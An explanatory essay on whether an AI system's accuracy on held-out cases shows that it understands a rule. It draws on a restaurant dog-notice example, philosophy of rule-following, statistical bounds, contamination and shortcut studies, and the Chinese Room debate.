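# Whether held-out application accuracy shows that an AI system understands the rules it applies

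## The argument from correct new cases to understanding

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers that a machine-learning system gives on cases its developers kept out of its training. Researchers ordinarily use it to test whether a system has learned something that carries over to new material. When the task is to apply a rule, such as a tax provision or a sign on a door, people may conclude from a high score that the system understands the rule. How far the score supports that conclusion depends partly on statistics and partly on what it means to understand a rule. Philosophers have argued over that question since Ludwig Wittgenstein, and lawyers face it whenever someone reads a statute correctly for a bad reason.

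*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) presented people and language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, with four visits to a restaurant. The owner has posted the notice "No Dogs Permitted" to stop unruly pets disturbing the customers. Joe brings his unruly dog and Steve brings no animal, so on any reading Joe breaks the rule and Steve does not. Derek, who is blind, breaks the rule's wording by bringing a well-trained guide dog, but he does nothing the owner wanted to prevent. Bill brings a naughty pet monkey, which is the sort of nuisance the owner had in mind but isn't a dog.

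Suppose a system reads a description of a visit and answers "broken" or "not broken". Somebody has to write the answer key, and two sensible people could disagree about Derek and Bill. Suppose the owner writes it and follows the rule's wording. Under that key, Joe and Derek broke the rule and Bill and Steve did not. The system matches the owner's answers on all four visits and on 970 of 1,000 new ones. Does it understand the rule?

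### Why developers hold cases back

Developers train a machine-learning system by showing it many descriptions of visits with the right answers attached, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers come close to the right ones. (A language model, already trained on a vast body of text, may instead get the rule in words, as a guest would.) Success on the training examples proves little, because a system with enough adjustable numbers can store them. Even very simple models have a version of this weakness. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare a model that fits a sloped line with one that predicts the same value every time. The sloped line never does worse on the training data, even when the data are random noise with nothing to learn.

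Developers therefore split their examples into a training set to fit the system and a test set to evaluate it. *Datasets*, a Google lesson for programmers, advises that success on new examples is stronger proof of a model's fitness than success on the training examples. It adds that the test set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and representative of the data as a whole. Nunes and colleagues compare the split to a school exam. A good mark on an exam that repeats the homework questions could come from memory or from learning, but a good mark on new questions about the same material is more likely to come from learning.

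According to the Edinburgh notes, the test set estimates the error to expect on a random future example. Random examples come from a distribution, the process that determines which kinds of case turn up and how often. At most restaurants, nearly every guest comes without an animal, and years may pass before anyone brings a monkey. The distribution affects what the score shows, because if only thirty of the thousand visits involve a dog, a system that answers "not broken" every time also gets 970 right.

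Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an introduction to a book by Moritz Hardt, describes splitting data into training and test sets as the one simple trick machine learning depends on. It then reports a standing complaint that researchers who compete on one public test set gradually fit their models to it.

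### According with a rule and following it

*Epistemic Rules* (Boghossian, 2008) uses a common format for rules, "If C, do A", where C is a type of situation and A a type of action. Some rules fit this format badly, such as the chess rule on castling, which permits a move but doesn't require it. The notice's rule is that guests must leave their dogs outside. A system that judges visits has a matching task: if a guest has brought in a dog, answer "broken", and otherwise answer "not broken". Applying the rule means doing this for a particular visit. The range of the rule is all the cases it covers, including future visits with breeds of dog that don't exist yet.

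An answer accords with a rule when it is the answer the rule requires, whatever the reason behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this with a number series. Someone following the rule "add 2" who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. But the opening numbers also accord with any number of other rules. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke invented "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that accord with both rules. For 68 + 57, an adder should answer 125 and a quadder should answer 5. Holding back some of the person's earlier sums as a test would not show which rule they were following, since those sums all use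 numbers below 57.

Following a rule means giving the answers it requires because it requires them. Boghossian argues that conforming to a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for following it. It is not sufficient because any behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that whatever a person does, she conforms to a rule telling her to do it if C, where C is anything that happens to be true at the time. A man who leaves his dog at home on a wet Tuesday conforms to "leave your dog at home on wet Tuesdays", but nobody would say he is following that rule. Conforming is not necessary because people can make mistakes while following a rule. A doorman following the owner's rule about dogs may miss the terrier in a guest's bag, or see it and say the wrong word.

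Boghossian holds that a person follows a rule only if accepting it is their reason for doing what it requires. If he answers an email the moment it arrives, he is following the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately" only if he replies because he has accepted that rule. If a malicious scientist had programmed his brain to reply, his brain might be following the rule, but he would not be. A calculator's internalised rule for addition explains its answers, on Boghossian's account, but the calculator does not act for reasons. "Because the rule requires it" can therefore mean only that a rule built into the system explains the answer, or it can also mean that the rule is the agent's reason for giving it.

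### The five steps

With these terms, the inference from score to understanding runs as follows.

1. The system scored highly on held-out cases. This fails if the cases were not really new because the training data contained them or close copies of them, a fault that researchers call contamination.
2. So it will do well on more cases of the same kind. This fails if the test was too small, or if the distribution changes afterwards, as it would if a training school for guide dogs opened next door.
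3. So it would apply the rule correctly across its range. This fails if the system goes wrong on out-of-distribution cases, that is, cases of a kind that was rare or absent in training.
4. So it is guided by the rule and not by something that coincides with it. This fails if the system relies on a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the tested cases but is not what the rule turns on.
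5. So it understands the rule. This fails if understanding takes more than the earlier steps have established.

Philosophers disagree about the last of these. On a performance-based account, understanding a rule means being able to apply it, and do related things with it, reliably. On a use-based account, it means having mastered the rule's use in a practice where people teach, correct and justify uses. Someone who holds a performance-based account might infer understanding directly from reliable application across the range, and treat what guides the system as a separate question.

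Specialists in human testing have long broken up inferences in this way. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to a framework by Kane, lists four steps between observing a performance and acting on the result: scoring the performance, taking the score to reflect performance in the test setting, extending that to performance in the real world, and using the score to make a decision. Each step needs its own evidence, and the guide recommends focusing on the most questionable assumption. Kane's chain ends in a decision or an action, so the argument about AI systems requires further inference to reach a claim about what the system is like.

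In experiments, systems that did well on new cases of a familiar kind have done worse when the cases varied more widely. For *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Odouard and Mitchell trained two networks on 30,000 visual puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. On 10,000 held-out puzzles, one network scored 73% and the other 89%. They then wrote new puzzles by hand around two concepts that had appeared in both networks' training, sameness and progression, and varied how each concept appeared. The weaker network's score fell to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and the stronger network's fell to 62% and 68%. These were small specialised systems, and the new puzzles were not tested on people, so some of the drop may come from harder puzzles. The original scores were still valid estimates of success on more puzzles like the old ones.

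Shortcuts are harder to spot because they produce right answers. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* gives the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" and asks what "it" refers to. A language model can pick the sports car merely because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together in its training text. Shortcuts also work in the restaurant example. A program that searches each description for the word "dog" gives all four of the owner's answers, but it would also turn away a guest who orders a hot dog. If the owner had followed the purpose of his rule instead, letting Derek in and turning Bill away, a program that searches for "unruly" and "naughty" would have scored four out of four.

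### Why an exam is usually enough for a pupil

A restaurant owner asks a trainee waiter a couple of awkward questions before letting him mind the door, rather than testing him on a thousand visits. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this is reasonable. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in many ways, but in practice they do so in only a few, structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can choose questions that reveal the mistake.

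They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each relevant case it counts as valid and 0 to each case it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of cases S such that the only interpretation in F_h that agrees with *f\** on every case in S is *f\** itself. Suppose that a waiter could interpret the notice in only four ways.

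| What the waiter thinks the notice bans | Joe (unruly dog) | Derek (guide dog) | Bill (monkey) | Steve (no animal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | broken | broken | not broken | not broken |
| Troublesome animals | broken | not broken | broken | not broken |
| All animals | broken | broken | broken | not broken |
| Dogs, except working dogs | broken | not broken | not broken | not broken |

Asking about Joe and Steve doesn't distinguish the four waiters, because they all give the same answers. Only a waiter who reads the notice as the owner does will say that Derek broke the rule and Bill did not. If the table lists every misreading a waiter might have, those two answers determine how he will judge every case in the range.

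The word-searching program, which gives the same answers as the waiter in the top row, is not in the table. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that a language model might have, and conclude that keystones chosen for people are valid tests of models if F_l is the same as F_h. It would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to be in F_h as well. Experiments are needed to find out whether that holds. Mancoridis and colleagues also point out that researchers used to be more cautious. When a program classified X-rays well, researchers drew conclusions about X-rays similar to those it had been tested on, and did not credit it with understanding vision.

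People also get the benefit of the doubt about what guides them. Boghossian observes that a person can learn a finite amount and then form rational beliefs in a potentially infinite variety of new circumstances, and he argues that the only plausible explanation is an internalised general rule. The same argument can be applied to the restaurant system, since stored answers can't explain why it is correct about visits it has never met. Nunes and colleagues reason similarly in treating a match with human judgments on unseen cases as much better evidence of generalisation. The strength of this argument depends on the competing explanations. There are hardly any for a waiter, but a program may be using a shortcut, and that possibility remains until somebody has looked for one.

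### Agreement, obedience and consciousness

Someone can understand a rule without approving of it. A waiter can think a rule idiotic and still apply it perfectly. Boghossian makes a related point about following rules. A gambler who bets everything he has on black after a long run of reds may be following a rule, and his bet makes sense given that rule, though nothing justifies it.

A person can understand a rule and still break it. The regular who hides her terrier under her coat does so because she understands the notice. Similarly, a system's correct verdicts on other people's visits are no evidence of how it would behave if the rule applied to the system itself.

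Consciousness is the most contested of the three. Kripke rejected the idea that a distinctive inner experience, known through introspection, could make a person mean addition and not quaddition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that such an experience would not rule out quaddition. If he is right, experience does not determine which rule a person understands, but understanding any rule could still require it. Boghossian thinks that people are aware, in some appropriate sense, of the grounds on which they form beliefs. A reader who thinks that this awareness requires consciousness, and that the restaurant system is not conscious, will reject the last step whether the system gives 970 correct answers or 1,000.

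## What a held-out score guarantees

If the thousand visits in the restaurant's test are independent draws from the same distribution as all future visits, statisticians can estimate how far the score of 970 is likely to be from the system's true accuracy, which is the share of all such visits it would judge correctly.

### Hoeffding's bound

Each test visit is scored 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and the test error is the average of these thousand numbers. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that if the developers settled on the system before looking at the test, each number has the same distribution as the result on any future visit, so the expected value of the average is the true error rate. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how much the average is likely to differ from that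 rate.

Write R for the true error rate, R̂ for the test error, n for the number of test cases and δ for the risk of being wrong that one is prepared to run. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, gives the one-sided version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

A two-sided margin uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so with 1,000 cases the margin is √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. This puts the true accuracy of the system that scored 97% between 92.7% and 100%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many developers each drew 1,000 visits, at most one in twenty would get a score more than 4.3 points from the true accuracy. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point would take about 18,400.

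Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which results vary as much as they can. Results vary much less when nearly every answer is right, and Gorriz also gives bounds that use the observed variation. With 30 errors in 1,000 cases and the constants from his experiments, the true error rate is below about 4.5% by these bounds, compared with 6.9% by the one-sided Hoeffding bound.

A system with a perfect test score can still make mistakes. One that misjudges 0.3% of visits has about a 5% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right (0.997^1,000). At 95% confidence, then, a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 is compatible with an error rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a restaurant chain with a million guests a year could expect about 3,000 wrong verdicts.

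All of this depends on the test cases being independent. If a developer writes fifty stories and makes twenty versions of each by changing the names, the thousand results provide much less evidence than results from a thousand separate stories. Cross-validation is a common case of this problem. Developers split their data into parts and hold out each part in turn, so the training sets overlap and the results are dependent. Gorriz shows that splitting the data into more parts doesn't necessarily add evidence. The margin also grows if developers use the test to choose a system. If they try 100 versions on the same thousand visits and report the best, the margin has to cover all 100 at once, and the standard correction widens it from 4.3 points to 6.4.

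### The same system at 95% and at 50%

In a divergent case, a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different outcomes, as with Derek's guide dog and Bill's monkey. Suppose the restaurant has decided to go by the rule's purpose in such cases, though lawyers dispute whether purpose should decide. Then Derek may stay with his dog, and Bill must take his monkey home.

Of the thousand test visits, 950 are ordinary, meaning the guest has an unruly dog or no animal. In the other 50, the divergent visits, the guest has a guide dog or a monkey. A system that checks only for a dog judges every ordinary visit correctly, but it turns away every guide dog and admits every monkey, so it scores 95%. On a test with 500 visits of each kind, the same system scores 50%. Its score equals the share of ordinary visits in the test, but someone who saw only the 95% couldn't tell that.

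Hoeffding's bound holds here. As long as one visit in twenty is divergent, 95% is a good estimate of how often the system will be right, but it doesn't measure how the system treats guests like Derek.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for the two groups. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality group by group, using the number of cases in each group. But 50 cases give a margin of about 19 points, so a system that judged 40 of the 50 divergent visits correctly could have a true accuracy on such visits between 61% and 99%. Reducing the margin to 4.3 points would require a thousand divergent visits, and the restaurant would have to wait for about 20,000 guests to get them. Developers could get divergent cases much faster by writing them, but the score would then estimate accuracy on the kinds of divergent case they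 thought of.

### Contamination

The guarantee also assumes that the test cases were new to the system. Developers who train a language model on a large part of the internet can't take this for granted. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a first wave of contamination studies, from 2022 onwards, that looked for exact copies of test items in training data. Later studies looked for partial copies, and more recent ones for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words.

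Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. One of its training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. Semantic duplicates were even more widespread, with at least one for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. When the researchers ran the filters that AI companies use to remove test items from training data, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

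To measure the effect, they split benchmarks in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the half whose duplicates the model had seen and on the other half. Training on texts that merely resembled the puzzles made hardly any difference. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. For MuSR, however, the flat score on the comparison benchmark could hide some improvement, because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing there, with 28% accuracy when guessing would give about 24%.

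The gain on the unseen half can't come from memorised answers, since the model was not trained on those puzzles in any wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation. A restaurant system trained on reworded versions of half the test visits might improve on the other half because it has learned how their author writes about dogs and waiters. Its score would then predict its accuracy reasonably well on more visits written by the same author, but poorly on real guests.

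### Shortcuts and underspecification

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many cases of systems that did well on standard benchmarks but failed under more demanding conditions, and traced these failures to shortcuts. Held-out cases from the training distribution cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works as well on them as it did in training. The system that only looks for a dog will pass any test of ordinary visits, however many the test includes.

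Later work suggests that a language model may rely on shortcuts even if it is large or answers confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations in training data and found that these associations led to consistent, confident errors. The errors persisted in larger models, and standard methods for detecting false statements missed them.

If developers know which shortcut to look for, they can reduce its effect without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each case so that the suspect feature changes, then take a weighted average of the first model's answers. In the restaurant, the second model might change a guest's hot dog to a sandwich. Their selection method performed nearly as well as models retrained on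 data in which the shortcut no longer worked. They also proved that the ideal weights depend on the training distribution, so in general nobody can recover them from the finished model and unlabelled cases alone.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One training procedure can produce many systems with equivalent held-out scores that behave differently in use. Sometimes the systems differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values before training. Two restaurant systems trained on the same visits could both score 970, even though one would admit the monkey and the other would turn it away. If the training visits included no monkeys, nothing in the data favours either answer.

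More recent results on language models are mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, which suggests that the seed matters most where examples are scarce. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how a small model, Pythia-14M, learns to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, and repeated the analysis on a much larger one, Pythia-410M. Versions of the small model trained from different seeds improved along very similar paths, but their most important components were in different layers.

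*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) is more reassuring. It tested models from three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in each of 96 configurations, and converted their accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations of phenomenon and configuration it was 0.16 or more. Underspecification seems to be a problem in some cases but not others, and an overall score doesn't show which.

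### Holding out cases, principles and domains

So far the restaurant has held out visits, but the system has trained on the notice that applies to them. The restaurant could also hold out the notice, by training the system on "No Smoking", "No Ball Games" and a hundred others, and showing it "No Dogs Permitted" for the first time in the test. Or it could hold out a whole domain, by training on notices in restaurants and testing on the rules of a bank. Success on each test supports a different conclusion. Two tests from 2026, of models meant to follow written principles, show how much the choice of what to hold out matters.

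In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included short reflections based on a constitution of 35 articles. They then wrote a held-out test, ConstitutionEval, with 678 new scenarios covering all the articles. The model sees each scenario with four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution, but it does not see the constitution itself. In one scenario, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme, and the relevant article forbids manipulation. Giving people the data on landfill savings complies, but enrolling everyone unless they opt out does not, nor does hanging tags on doors to shame the last household in the block.

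Minder and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. In an early version of the test, the wrong options contained phrases such as "without telling her", and removing these increased the test's difficulty more than any other change did. They also balanced the lengths of the options. Their own models picked whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, regardless of content, so the researchers showed every item in four different orders and combined the results.

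The model whose initial training included the reflections throughout scored 66.7%. A comparison model with the same final stage of training but no reflections scored 55.2%, and guessing would give 25%, so the reflections evidently helped. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model that Minder and colleagues had not trained, scored 94.2% on a sample of 240 items without access to the constitution. This was partly by design. They wanted scenarios in which a careful reader could see what was wrong with the other options, so they discarded revised items that another large model couldn't solve without the constitution. The result still makes it harder to infer knowledge of a rule from correct answers on new cases, because a model may answer correctly without knowing the rule, as a guest with ordinary manners would judge Joe and Steve correctly without having read the notice.

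In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 157 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, such as that responses should be friendly, and randomly assigned 125 to training, 16 to testing and 16 to validation. Their method, Reflect-Reasoning, trains a model to draft a response, criticise the draft against whatever principles it is given, and revise it. In the test, the model receives principles it has never trained on. This comes closer to testing whether the model can apply an unfamiliar rule, because generally good behaviour is less likely to be enough to pass.

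A language model acted as judge, comparing the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model under the same principles. Across five models, the trained version won between 82.5% and 94.7% of the comparisons, and between 66.8% and 86.9% when the untrained model also had instructions to criticise and revise its draft. Bell and colleagues then tested finance and medicine, each with its own principles. There, the trained version won between 51.5% and 90.5% of the comparisons against the untrained model with ordinary instructions. The lowest of these win rates is within the margin of error of 50%.

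A response can win the comparison and still break the principle if the other response breaks it more badly, so a win rate does not measure accuracy. Bell and colleagues counted serious violations separately because averages can hide such rare events. On the held-out principles, their training lowered the rate of violations in all five models compared with ordinary instructions, and in four of the five compared with instructions to criticise and revise.

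Sixteen principles are also a small sample for a claim about new principles in general. Sixteen independent draws give a Hoeffding margin of about 34 points, and having the judge read more responses under each principle doesn't reduce it. And because the split was random, the held-out principles are of the same general kind as the 125 in training.

The answers were also less settled than the restaurant's. Human judges agreed with the majority of the other judges in only 52.2% to 73.0% of comparisons, depending on the material. Bell and colleagues left out a third domain, law, because they had trouble validating the judge there.

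### Does mastery require being right every time?

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that high average accuracy is the wrong goal for a system that reasons deductively. They think it should aim at exact learning, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. Statistical learning tries to minimise the expected error on a case drawn from some distribution, while exact learning tries to minimise the error on the worst possible input. If answers are simply right or wrong, a single mistake on any input therefore counts as failure. They consider this the only sensible target for a general-purpose system, because its developers don't know what distribution of cases its users will bring.

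They also prove that random examples can be very inefficient for this purpose. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a share p of cases. If a learner has seen fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, then for at least one of the two rules, it has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify that rule when it is the correct one. This is because the learner can't tell the rules apart until it sees a case on which they disagree.

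One of their examples uses a string of binary digits, which the learner splits in half and reads as two numbers. Under the first rule, the answer is "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and under the second, only if it is greater. With 40 digits, the two halves are equal about once in a million strings, so the theorem requires more than 500,000 examples. A held-out test of 1,000 strings has roughly a one in a thousand chance of containing one on which the rules differ, so a system that had learned the wrong rule would almost always get full marks. Kripke's quaddition example is similar, although he asked what makes it true that a person means one rule and not the other.

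György and colleagues connect this to failures in practice, citing a 2023 experiment in which models learned to solve simple logic problems almost perfectly but failed on the same type of problem when it was generated by a different method. A model trained on worked steps as well as answers had an accuracy that rounded to 100% on the familiar problems and reached 99.9% on the others, which György and colleagues still don't count as exact learning. They concede that newer models often fix the failures that researchers report, and that continued progress might eventually produce systems that are coherent for practical purposes, but they argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They also accept that exactness is very hard to verify. Checking every input in the 40-digit example would take about a trillion tests, so they look to mathematical proofs about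 the system instead.

This is a reasonable standard for safety-critical software, but it seems too strict for mastering a rule, because competent people make mistakes and one wrong answer would disqualify them too. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly still understands addition, and the doorman who missed the terrier was still following the owner's rule. György and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They set the philosophical arguments aside and limit their demand to problems specific enough that nobody disputes the answer, which covers the 40-digit strings better than it covers Derek.

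Their argument does bring out a difference that the reply about human error can obscure. A tired waiter who gets 3% of visits wrong makes scattered mistakes and usually recognizes them when a colleague points them out. A system can get 3% wrong because it misjudges every guide dog. Both score 970 out of 1,000, but only the waiter's errors look like slips. To tell the two apart, somebody has to sort the 30 wrong answers by kind of case and then test more cases of any kind that keeps appearing.

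## Understanding as reliable performance

The system that misjudges every guide dog lacks an ability that the tired waiter has. On a performance-based account, understanding a rule is having abilities like this one and nothing more, so an examiner only has to test the right abilities.

### An oral exam and a bank balance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's place. He accepted that a machine might lose the game and still think in some way very unlike ours, but said we need not worry about this possibility if a machine could play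 well.

One objection came from Professor Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already play a version of the game, the oral exam, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The poet says it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. The later questions depend on earlier answers, so a memorised speech would be little help. Turing also thought that anyone who rejects such evidence because the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine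 would have to reject it for other people too.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the picture of the mind that makes this kind of doubt seem reasonable. On that picture, which he traced to Descartes, each mind has a private life that other people can only guess at. Yet teachers, examiners and magistrates settle questions about other people's minds every day, and they know how to correct their mistakes. Ryle compared the picture's defenders to a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is, when the University is the way those things are organised. Ryle might say that we look for the same wrong type of thing if we watch a waiter apply the notice, explain it to guests and correct a colleague, and then ask where his understanding is.

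Ryle treated understanding as a disposition, meaning a fact about what someone would do in various circumstances. Brittleness is a simple disposition, which a glass shows in one way, by breaking easily, but understanding shows itself in many ways. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post, quotes Ryle's description of the exercises of such dispositions as "indefinitely heterogeneous" and his complaint that philosophers tend to expect uniform ones. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, explains the idea with a bank account. A balance is shorthand for a large set of if-thens, such as that the bank will honour payments up to a certain amount and that its machines will pay out cash in certain denominations. It is not a report about containers inside the bank. A customer who only withdraws ten pounds from the same machine has checked just one of these if-thens.

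### Six abilities, of which a test of verdicts samples two

Ryle didn't list the abilities that make up understanding a rule, but the philosopher Alison Hills did so for a closely related case, understanding why something is so. She argues that a person can correctly believe that p because q without understanding why p, for instance by memorising the explanation. Understanding also requires a grasp of how p and q are related, which she spells out as a set of abilities. In the table, p is the fact that Derek broke the rule, and q, the reason, is that he brought in a dog. The owner is going by his wording here. The letters p′ and q′ stand for a similar fact and its reason.

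| Ability | In the restaurant | Does a test of held-out verdicts sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | The owner says that a guide dog is still a dog, and the trainee sees why that settles Derek's case | No |
| Explain why p in one's own words | The trainee tells Derek why the dog can't come in | No |
| Conclude p from q | Told that Derek has brought a dog, the trainee concludes that he broke the rule | Yes |
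| Conclude p′ from q′ | Told that a guest has a puppy in her handbag, the trainee concludes that she broke it too | Yes, for the kinds of case in the test |
| Given p, supply q | Told that Derek broke the rule, the trainee says it was because of the dog and not the white stick | No |
| Given p′, supply q′ | Told that the guest with the handbag broke the rule, the trainee names the puppy | No |

The test measures even the two middle abilities only indirectly. Hills requires the trainee to draw the conclusion from the reason, but the test records only the conclusion. A program that answered "broken" whenever a description mentioned a white stick would get Derek's case right.

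A good way to detect such a program is to change one detail and ask again. If Derek keeps his stick but leaves the dog at home, the verdict should change. Visits drawn at random seldom come in pairs like this. Quanta Magazine describes a test built from such pairs, in which a single word changes the answer. In one pair, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" (the cup) is full, or until "it" (the bottle) is empty. On a set of 44,000 such sentences, the best language models at the time got close to 90% right, against about 94% for people. A follow-up study used only sentences that still had their twin and required correct answers to both. The models did much worse than people. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows that a system can have high average accuracy and still handle altered cases poorly.

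A test of verdicts also leaves out most of what follows from a rule. The trainee should be able to work out that the person taking bookings ought to warn dog owners, and that Bill would be in trouble if the owner changed the notice to "No Animals".

Some philosophers think the abilities Hills describes add nothing to the ordinary ones people use to learn a correct explanation. Ryle would probably have objected that her standard is too demanding. He wrote that many people can use concepts well without being able to state the rules that govern them, like villagers who know their way around the parish but can't read a map. A waiter who never makes a mistake at the door but can only say "it's a dog, isn't it?" might understand the notice by Ryle's standard but not by Hills's. Under either standard, a test of his verdicts doesn't show whether he can do more than sort visits.

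### The argument in premises

Applied to an AI system, the account gives this argument.

1. To understand a rule is to have certain abilities: applying it to new cases across its range, explaining the verdicts, working out what follows from the rule, and changing the verdict when the relevant details change.
2. A system has an ability if it would succeed reliably in suitable conditions, whatever mechanism produces the success. (The mechanism is the computation inside the system that produces its answers.)
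3. This system would succeed reliably at all these things.
4. Therefore, this system understands the rule.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. The first premise matches how teachers judge understanding. When a pupil can't handle a slightly different problem, the teacher stops saying that the pupil understands, without needing to examine the pupil's brain. The second premise guards against prejudice. Block accepts this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), even though the paper became a standard attack on accounts of this type. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

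Block also improves the second premise for his opponents. If intelligence were a disposition to respond sensibly, a paralysed person, or one who chose to act stupid, would lack it. He therefore replaces "disposition" with "capacity", since someone can have a capacity without being willing or physically able to use it. For example, a waiter who lets every dog in because he is sulking can still understand the notice.

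The best-known objections come from Block and John Searle. Each describes something that gives all the right answers but, he claims, lacks the relevant mental quality.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The program could also answer no, because its developers had given it general information about restaurants.

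Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese, but the instructions identify the symbols purely by shape and tell him which ones to hand back when he receives others. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of the stories, and neither would a computer running the same program, because it has nothing that he lacks.

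According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that no part of him would.

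That inference is weaker than it looks, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man isn't coated in enamel, for example, though some of his teeth are. Searle has a second answer for people who say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than this, so Searle is begging the question here, as he accuses the systems reply of doing.

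A defender of the performance-based account can ask what else the man can do. He can't order a dish without pork from a Chinese menu when asked to in English, or tell his wife what the stories were about. These failures explain why it seems obvious that he doesn't understand Chinese, and on this account he doesn't. They also suggest that answering questions about stories is too narrow a test of the system. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle replied that he could sit inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and sending symbols to the legs, without knowing what any of them were for. The wider abilities would then belong to the robot, and the question would again be whether we can infer anything about the larger system from the man's ignorance.

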